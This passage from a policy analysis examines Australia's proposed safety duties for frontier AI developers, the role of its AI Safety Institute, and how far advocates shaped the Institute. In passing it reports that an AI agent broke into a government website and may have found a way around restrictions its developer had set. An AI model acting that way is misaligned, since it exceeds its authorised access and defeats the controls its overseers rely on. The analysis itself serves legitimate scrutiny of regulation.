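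Many of the recommendations may be less firm than "accepted" suggests, because a government can accept advice to consider something and then decide against it. The third, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and another is to consider options for reforming the criminal law. However, Albanese went further than the review by announcing that he would make reporting mandatory.

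### The proposed duties and penalties

Albanese said the government would legislate safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, and create a regulator to enforce them. So lists six duties. A company would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of developing and deploying a model
- identify and reduce major risks from its models
- notify the government of cyber security incidents
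- allow independent assessment of its models
- publish and maintain a framework for safety, security, governance and risk management
- adapt as the technology and the rules change.

The New Indian Express says companies would also have to report "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. This matters because an agent can do something alarming without breaking into anything.

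The duty to notify would deal most directly with what happened in June. The government wants notification to be rapid but has not said whether that means hours or weeks. Even a one-month deadline, counted from the day of the breach, would have brought the news forward by almost two months. If the deadline were counted only from when a company noticed an incident, the company's own monitoring would matter as much as the deadline.

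The first duty might have done more to prevent the breach, because it applies during development as well as after release. Independent assessment might have come too late for a prototype still in training. None of the six duties, as So lists them, would require a developer to wait for an assessment result before releasing a model, or allow the regulator to stop the release.

The duties also apply only to companies that operate in Australia. An agent can reach an Australian website from anywhere, so a developer with no Australian business could cause the same kind of incident without being covered. OpenAI would be easier to regulate than most developers because it has a strong interest in the Australian market and is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney.

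The government has promised significant penalties but has given no amounts. According to Information Age, the review suggested criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if an AI model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

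The offence would address a difficulty with hacking laws, which normally apply to a person who knowingly gains access without permission. OpenAI has said the June incident was unintentional, and an AI agent is not a person whom a court can punish. Several Australian AI experts wanted the government to prosecute OpenAI, although it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. When a journalist asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

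Under the proposed offence, the two sides would argue about what counts as reasonable steps, and prosecutors would not need to show that anyone at the company wanted the break-in. A developer could say that it had restricted its agent and that the agent had unexpectedly found a way around the restrictions. Prosecutors could reply that by 2026 everyone in the industry knew agents sometimes did this. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, seemed to prefer the second view, saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". New offences do not normally apply to earlier events, so OpenAI is unlikely to be charged with this one over the June breach.

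Burke also wanted the government to use AI to find weaknesses in its own systems before others did. In October the government had taken several websites offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a widely used programming language.

### Where the Institute fits

Officials said the Institute would carry out the independent assessments. It would still have no powers of its own, but the regulator could penalise a company that refused to cooperate. The three bodies would divide the work roughly as follows:

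| Body | Position in early December 2026 | Main job | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of AI | In the prime minister's department since July | Coordinates policy and the design of the standards | None |
| The Institute | In the industry department, operational since June | Tests models and advises government; would assess models under the standards | None of its own |
| AI safety regulator | Proposed, needs legislation | Would enforce the standards | Significant penalties, details to come |

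This arrangement would fix one of the Institute's main weaknesses: developers can currently turn it away. But labs might be more guarded about sharing embarrassing test results with the Institute if its reports could lead to fines. The government will have to decide whether the Institute must pass everything it learns to the regulator, including what labs tell it under their memorandums.

The other problem is capacity. The Institute has about A$7.5 million a year and can now choose which models to test, but a law that covers every frontier company could require many more assessments. The Australian Computer Society asked the government to set skill requirements for people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. "Where are those people in the plan?" asked its chief executive. The Institute may need more staff, or may have to hire outside firms for some of the testing.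 White describes the requirement as "third-party model evaluation", which would allow the use of outside firms.

Existing regulators would presumably keep handling everyday harms. The new body would deal only with frontier companies, so the new plan is narrower than the 2024 guardrails, which could also have applied to an Australian bank or hospital. But it could be tougher on the few companies that build frontier models, because it adds outside assessment and a dedicated regulator. The government can argue that the new plan is consistent with the National AI Plan, in which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources promised to "introduce targeted laws where needed".

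### Reactions and the position in December

OpenAI did not publicly oppose the plan. A spokesperson said the company would work with the government on the legislation and was studying the recommendations. It was in a poor position to object so soon after apologising to parliament, and the details that will cost it money are still undecided.

Anna-Maria Arabia, the chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wanted the country to attract the computing power that developers use to train models, and called copyright licensing the first and main barrier. A government does have more influence over a company with expensive equipment in the country, but Australia already regulates many imported products, such as medicines, by controlling who may sell them.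 Her proposal could also conflict with Albanese's promise to artists.

At the November press conference, Albanese again called Australia "a first mover". As with his July claim, the European Union had acted earlier. Australia might still be early in writing rules in response to an AI agent that broke into a government website by itself.

Some reports made the plan sound more advanced than it was. In one, So wrote that the government "has established" the regulator and "is requiring" companies to report incidents. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) more accurately reported that the government would create the regulator through legislation.

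As of early December 2026, frontier developers in Australia have none of these duties, and the Institute still tests their models by agreement. The government plans to introduce the safety duties in early 2027, in the same legislation as the rules on data centres and copyright. Those rules are more controversial, so disputes over electricity or songwriters' pay could delay the safety duties, including the duty to report a rogue agent.

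## How far advocates shaped the Institute

On the day of the announcement, Greg Sadler said in the Australians for AI Safety press release that the decision "wouldn't have happened without sustained effort" from the experts, researchers and citizens who had signed letters, made submissions and contacted politicians. This is a strong claim, because it means there would have been no Institute without the campaign.

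Other groups claimed less credit. The engineering academy, ATSE, was pleased that the government had taken up its recommendation. The Business Council of Australia said the National AI Plan "picks up many of the actions we've advocated for" and listed seven, including creating an institute and relying on existing laws instead of a standalone AI Act. All three groups have an incentive to claim influence, because their members or donors want their lobbying to succeed.

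ATSE's claim is the easiest to doubt because its report came out only a week before the announcement, though ministers may have seen a draft earlier.

### Five explanations

Pressure from the campaign is one of five plausible explanations for the Institute. Each leads to different expectations:

- If the campaign mattered most, ministers or their staff should have dealt with campaigners before the decision. The Institute should also resemble what campaigners wanted, even where other groups wanted something else.
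- If Australia was keeping promises it made at the summits and in the international network, it should have acted fairly soon after Seoul, and officials should have treated an institute as something the country owed.
- Ministers may have needed a safety measure to announce once they dropped the mandatory guardrails. They would then have settled both matters at about the same time, and chosen something cheap with no power over companies.
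- The department may have given its existing safety work a name and more money. Some of the Institute's work should then have been under way already.
- If business and unions were behind it, they should have asked for an institute before the decision and got the version they wanted.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Some facts fit several of them and so don't help to decide between them. For example, one would expect a small advisory branch inside the department if ministers needed a substitute for the guardrails, if the department expanded its own work, or if the Business Council got its way.

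### Timing and official papers

The summits alone cannot explain the timing. Eighteen months passed between the Seoul summit and the announcement, and in July 2025 officials were still giving their minister a noncommittal answer. On the day of the announcement, Ayres said the government had been working on the Institute "over the course of the last few months". Whatever persuaded ministers to act therefore probably happened after the May 2025 election.

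During those months, new ministers took over, the Productivity Commission advised against the guardrails, and the campaign, the Business Council and the unions all made new proposals. Of these developments, the guardrails question best matches the timing of the decision on the Institute, since the government settled both between mid-July and early December.

The government's schedule is enough to explain the November timing without lobbying. The government had promised its AI plan by the end of the year, and the December budget update was the new ministers' first regular chance to fund anything, since the 2025–26 budget had come out before the election.

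The Department of Industry, Science and Resources told Ayres in its submission of 24 November that "some elements" of the Institute were already in place. These were early versions of its monitoring of upstream risks and downstream harms, and of its work with other countries. One of the submission's contacts was already the manager of AI safety and programs. In an email released by the Department of Home Affairs, the industry department's AI Governance Branch, which Kate Conroy later took over, asked another agency to mark which harms and laws were due for review.

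The department could build much of the Institute by expanding what it already had, but it still needed its own capability to test frontier models, which Good Ancestors had wanted since 2023. This is only weak evidence that the campaign shaped the Institute, because the British institute was best known for testing and the Business Council had also asked for testing methods.

The government's decision to scrap its AI advisory body supports the idea that ministers needed something to announce. The government spent nearly A$200,000 and 15 months shortlisting 12 of almost 300 applicants, according to Information Age's *Govt spent $200k on AI group before axing it*. It then abandoned the body and later told officials to blame the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI". Without the Institute, the government would have dropped two safety measures in 2025 with little to replace them.

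An institute also suited a divided Labor Party. In *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, Middleton (2026) writes that some people in Labor wanted to minimise regulation and offer frontier companies legal exemptions, while others wanted tight limits on AI. She was writing about mid-2026, but if the split already existed in 2025, both sides could have accepted an advisory institute.

### What ministers said about Seoul

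Ministers did not mention the campaign when they announced the Institute, but this is weak evidence against its influence because ministers seldom credit lobby groups. Their wording is more revealing, as Charlton spoke of a commitment to establish an institute, which went further than what officials had said the day before. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025) also described the announcement more mildly, saying it confirmed Australia's commitment to join the international network.

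Charlton gave the same version that campaigners had used since August 2024. Ministers could have got it from another source, since the Business Council and Electronic Frontiers Australia also cited Seoul in 2025.

Even so, this is probably the clearest public sign of the campaign's influence. Advocates treated a loosely worded declaration as a promise and complained for over a year that Australia was breaking it, and ministers eventually described it as one too. The summits and the campaign are therefore compatible explanations for the Institute. The declaration gave campaigners something to hold the government to, and without the campaigners it might have been forgotten.

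### The emails with Charlton's office

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) has released emails between Charlton's office and Good Ancestors. According to the department's disclosure log, the applicant asked for everything the office held since 1 January 2025, but the earliest message is from 23 July. The collection is probably incomplete, since the campaign said in May that it was sending Charlton its open letter, which is not among the released emails. Good Ancestors dealt separately with Ayres's office.

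Officials blacked out most of the names. Sadler probably wrote at least one of the emails, because a quotation in it opens with the same sentence as his public statement on the Institute.

The first email followed a meeting that morning, at which Charlton had apparently asked what Australia could usefully do about AI safety. The charity replied that, "setting aside regulation", the country should speed up technical safety work and could "invent the airbags and crumple zones of AI". It said companies would want someone other than a model's maker to check the model, and that an institute would help the market for these checks grow. The charity also argued for an AI Act that would require developers and deployers to follow best-practice standards. A minister or regulator could update the standards without going back to parliament, as they can with Australia's standards for aircraft and cars.

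The next day the charity wrote again, about the Trump administration's new AI plan. It suggested that Australia could support a message of "accelerating safety rather than blocking AI progress".

The charity lobbied shrewdly by asking for both an institute and a law but making the case for each separately, so a minister who did not want the law could still accept the institute. Four months later, the government accepted the institute but not the law. The timing of the meeting, eight days after officials last updated the noncommittal July brief, is also consistent with the campaign having made a difference. But the office's replies were polite thanks that don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

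In August the charity sent Charlton's office its survey of experts on AI threats, presenting it as a first attempt at the "gap analysis" of AI laws that the government and the Productivity Commission wanted. The office put the charity in touch with Simon Writer, the head of the division that was to house the Institute. The charity had to send Writer a reminder, but by early October it had spoken to the department and found the conversation helpful. It complained that a new Treasury review had illustrated AI risk with a robot vacuum cleaner bumping into furniture.

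Campaigners had therefore reached a minister and a senior official responsible for the matter well before the announcement. However, the emails about the survey concern gaps in the law and do not record what the charity told the department about an institute.

On 5 November Charlton attended a breakfast at Parliament House where CivAI, an American group, demonstrated how people could misuse AI. According to the charity, he said he was keen to hear more from it and from Global Shield, another group concerned with catastrophic risks, while the government developed its plan. The charity followed up on 17 November, saying it would be "great to see" an institute and incident reporting in the plan. From its wording, the charity apparently did not know that the government had already decided on an institute.

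### The proposal of 20 November

Three days later, after a meeting at Parliament House, the charity emailed Charlton's office a full proposal for an institute. Officials were already drafting the media release, so this email came too late to cause the decision.

The ideas in the proposal may have reached the government earlier by another route. Good Ancestors had written it with the Gradient Institute about a year before. The Gradient Institute had a member on the government's temporary expert group in 2024, and in 2025 it helped write the official guidance on adopting AI, according to its own account. It therefore had contacts in government, though nobody has published evidence that it used them to pass on the proposal.

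On the morning of 24 November, the office asked the charity for a quick talk, and the charity then supplied a quotation praising the idea of an institute. "Fantastic, thanks heaps!" the office replied. The exchange shows that the office valued the charity's approval, but not that it had followed the charity's advice. The government was about to drop the guardrails, so it had good reason to want praise from people who cared about AI safety.

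The emails contain better evidence of influence on another subject, synthetic DNA, which people can order from overseas and could use to build a pathogen. The charity sent a paper on it along with the institute proposal. The charity wanted the government to require safety screening of all synthetic DNA imports, and suggested a sentence for the plan. The office replied that evening that it had followed up with the department.

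Ayres's office told officials on 9 November that Charlton and his team might make further changes to the plan's text, according to emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). The published plan mentioned a group of agencies, led by Home Affairs, working on AI and synthetic biology. In February 2026 the charity told Ayres's office it had been "excited that this made it into the plan".

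The charity's lobbying may have led to that sentence, although the group of agencies already existed and officials may have planned to mention it anyway. The charity did not get the screening rule, which it had said would cost the government nothing. In May 2026 over 125 people signed a letter asking the agriculture minister, Julie Collins, for the same rule. If late lobbying could secure at most a mention of existing work, it is unlikely to have secured a new institute in five days.

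AI companies had access too. In August 2025 a representative of OpenAI wrote to Ayres's office under the subject "Confidential briefing", and later suggested that the minister could be quoted in a forthcoming release, according to emails from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). The disclosure log also lists document releases about contact with Anthropic and Microsoft. The log shows that Good Ancestors was competing for attention with companies that had far more money, but it can't show who had the most influence, because its contents depend on what applicants chose to ask for.

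### After the decision

Messages after 25 November cannot help explain why the government created the Institute. They bear only on whether the charity shaped it afterwards.

On 9 December the charity sent Charlton's office the first results of its survey of possible recruits and warned that such people "aren't browsing APS [Australian Public Service] jobs". It wanted the government to approach them directly. Charlton's office replied, noting that the charity was now in touch with the department. The released emails don't show whether the department changed its hiring as a result.

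By March 2026 the main subject was copyright. The charity proposed a permit that would let companies train AI in Australia for a fee, and a separate public fund for artists. It admitted that this was a "slightly uncomfortable landing", because it usually called for more regulation of the industry. In May Charlton's office introduced the charity to the attorney-general's office, which was working on copyright.

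By then the two sides clearly knew each other well, but they may not have been as close before the decision. The charity may have gained some of this access because it had publicly supported the Institute.

In April the department also held information sessions on the Institute for unions, industry groups, community advocates and charities, Charlton said in his July speech. Officials had already chosen the Institute's four teams by February, and had attached "key messages" for the sessions to their submission that month. So the sessions were probably meant to explain the design more than to change it.

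### Business and unions

In June 2025 the Business Council of Australia (2025) recommended an institute that would "focus on technical AI safety, international cooperation and standardised best practice". By December 2025 the government had announced an institute without regulatory powers and decided against an AI Act.

This fits the Business Council's wishes better than the campaign's, but the council did not get everything, because the Institute has neither industry funding nor statutory independence. No set of emails about the council's lobbying on the Institute has been published to compare with those of Good Ancestors. The council's success may mean only that it and the government already agreed.

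In July 2025 the Australian Council of Trade Unions asked for measures other than an institute. It wanted employers to negotiate enforceable agreements with staff before introducing AI, and a new regulator and a national AI Act to back these agreements, iTnews reported in *Union calls for 'mandatory' employee consultations on AI programs*. The council welcomed the Institute after ministers announced it (*Unions welcome new AI Safety Institute*). Union support made the Institute easier to announce, but there is little sign that it caused the decision. The unions' influence is clearer in the plan's passages on workers, which Ayres's office had asked officials to expand.

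### What advocates asked for and what they got

Advocates did not all want the same things, but their main requests compare with the results as follows:

| Subject | Request | Position in early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An institute | A government body that tests frontier models | Announced in November 2025, operational since June 2026 | Granted |
| An AI law | An Australian AI Act with binding guardrails | Guardrails set aside in 2025; narrower duties proposed for frontier companies | Not granted so far |
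| Frontier focus | A mission centred on severe or catastrophic risks | Testing concentrates on frontier models, but the Institute also monitors everyday harms | Partly granted |
| Funding | A$8 million to A$50 million a year | An average of about A$7.5 million a year | Just below the minimum |
| Leadership | A specialist in frontier AI safety with credibility in Silicon Valley | Kate Conroy, a philosopher known for work on AI in government and defence | Mostly not granted |
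| Independence | A body separate from the promotion of AI adoption | Separate from the National AI Centre, but in the same department | Partly granted |

The campaign got its central request, but little that would have cost the government much money or restricted companies. The outcome on the law may change if parliament passes the duties proposed in November 2026. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported that the proposal followed the breach of the Medicare portal, however, so the campaign could not take much of the credit.

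A match between what campaigners requested and what the government did is also weak evidence of influence. When campaigners launched their election letter in March 2025, they wrote in *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* that they had "calibrated" their requests to what they could realistically achieve. This made them more likely to ask for things the government might have done anyway.

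The same caution applies to the closest match in wording. Kate Chaney's *AI Policy Whitepaper*, written before the announcement, gave an institute three functions: monitoring new and existing risks, working with foreign institutes and AI developers, and giving regulators technical help. These are very close to the three objectives officials set in February 2026. But officials could have arrived at the same list without reading the paper, because the department was already doing some of the monitoring and international work, and it needed to give regulators technical help once the government had decided to rely on existing laws.

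In a proposal written in about 2024, Good Ancestors and Gradient identified AI agents as a gap in the work of other countries' institutes. Agents were also the subject of the Institute's first publication, a report it commissioned from Gradient on the risks of agents interacting across different organisations.

This may be the best evidence that advocates influenced the Institute's work, but there is another possible explanation. Gradient had published a report on interacting agents in 2025 and had taken part in the international network's tests of agents, so the department knew its work and had reasons to hire it whether or not anyone had read the proposal. Gradient also had a financial interest in the idea, since it had helped propose a body that later paid it for research.

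### From signatory to staff member

Paul Salmon signed the campaign's open letter in 2025 and started work at the Institute in July 2026. In his statement for the letter, he supported an institute and an AI Act, and said Australia was "fast losing the opportunity" to make AI safe. As the Institute's Safety Science Research Lead, he can now influence what it studies.

By appointing him, the department showed it was willing to hire someone who had publicly asked for more than the government had agreed to. That isn't evidence that the campaign got him the job or influenced the decision to create the Institute, which ministers had announced more than seven months before he started.

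This coincidence is not surprising. The letter had over 200 signatures within two weeks, and Australia has few experts on AI safety, so the department would have had trouble hiring several of them without including a signatory. Salmon also had other qualifications. In *Paul Matthew Salmon*, his profile for the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, he describes AI safety as a central part of his research and says that some of the risks are existential. He thinks they are best managed through human factors, his own field, and not mainly through the frontier-model testing that campaigners most wanted.

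### Existence, timing, design and funding

The campaign probably had a moderate influence on whether Australia got an institute. Advocates persistently asked for one from 2024, when neither major party had taken a position, and they made the Seoul Declaration harder for ministers to ignore. They also put the case to Charlton in person in the months when the government was deciding.

But Sadler's claim that the decision would not have happened otherwise goes further than the evidence. The Business Council wanted an institute too, the department was already doing part of the work, and ministers needed a safety measure to go with their plan. Without the campaign, they would probably still have announced something, but it might have been a larger team in the department or another advisory group rather than an institute that tests frontier models.

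Advocates had little influence on the Institute's timing. They asked for funding in the pre-election budget and didn't get it, and neither major party promised an institute during the election campaign. When ministers acted, they followed the timetable of their own AI plan and the December budget update.

Advocates had at most a small influence on the Institute's design. Its interest in AI agents may owe something to Good Ancestors and Gradient, and its emphasis on frontier testing is close to what the campaign wanted. The features that matter most to companies and regulators, such as the lack of powers and the reliance on existing laws, came from the government's wider decision about regulation, which was the opposite of what the campaign had argued for.

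There is no clear sign that advocates influenced the funding. The permanent budget of A$7.9 million a year is almost the same as the minimum figure of A$8 million that Good Ancestors gave the Treasury in January 2025, so the government could have used that figure as a guide. More likely, the budget is simply what a branch of about 30 people costs. Chaney later proposed up to A$100 million a year, but this had not led to any announced increase by early December 2026.
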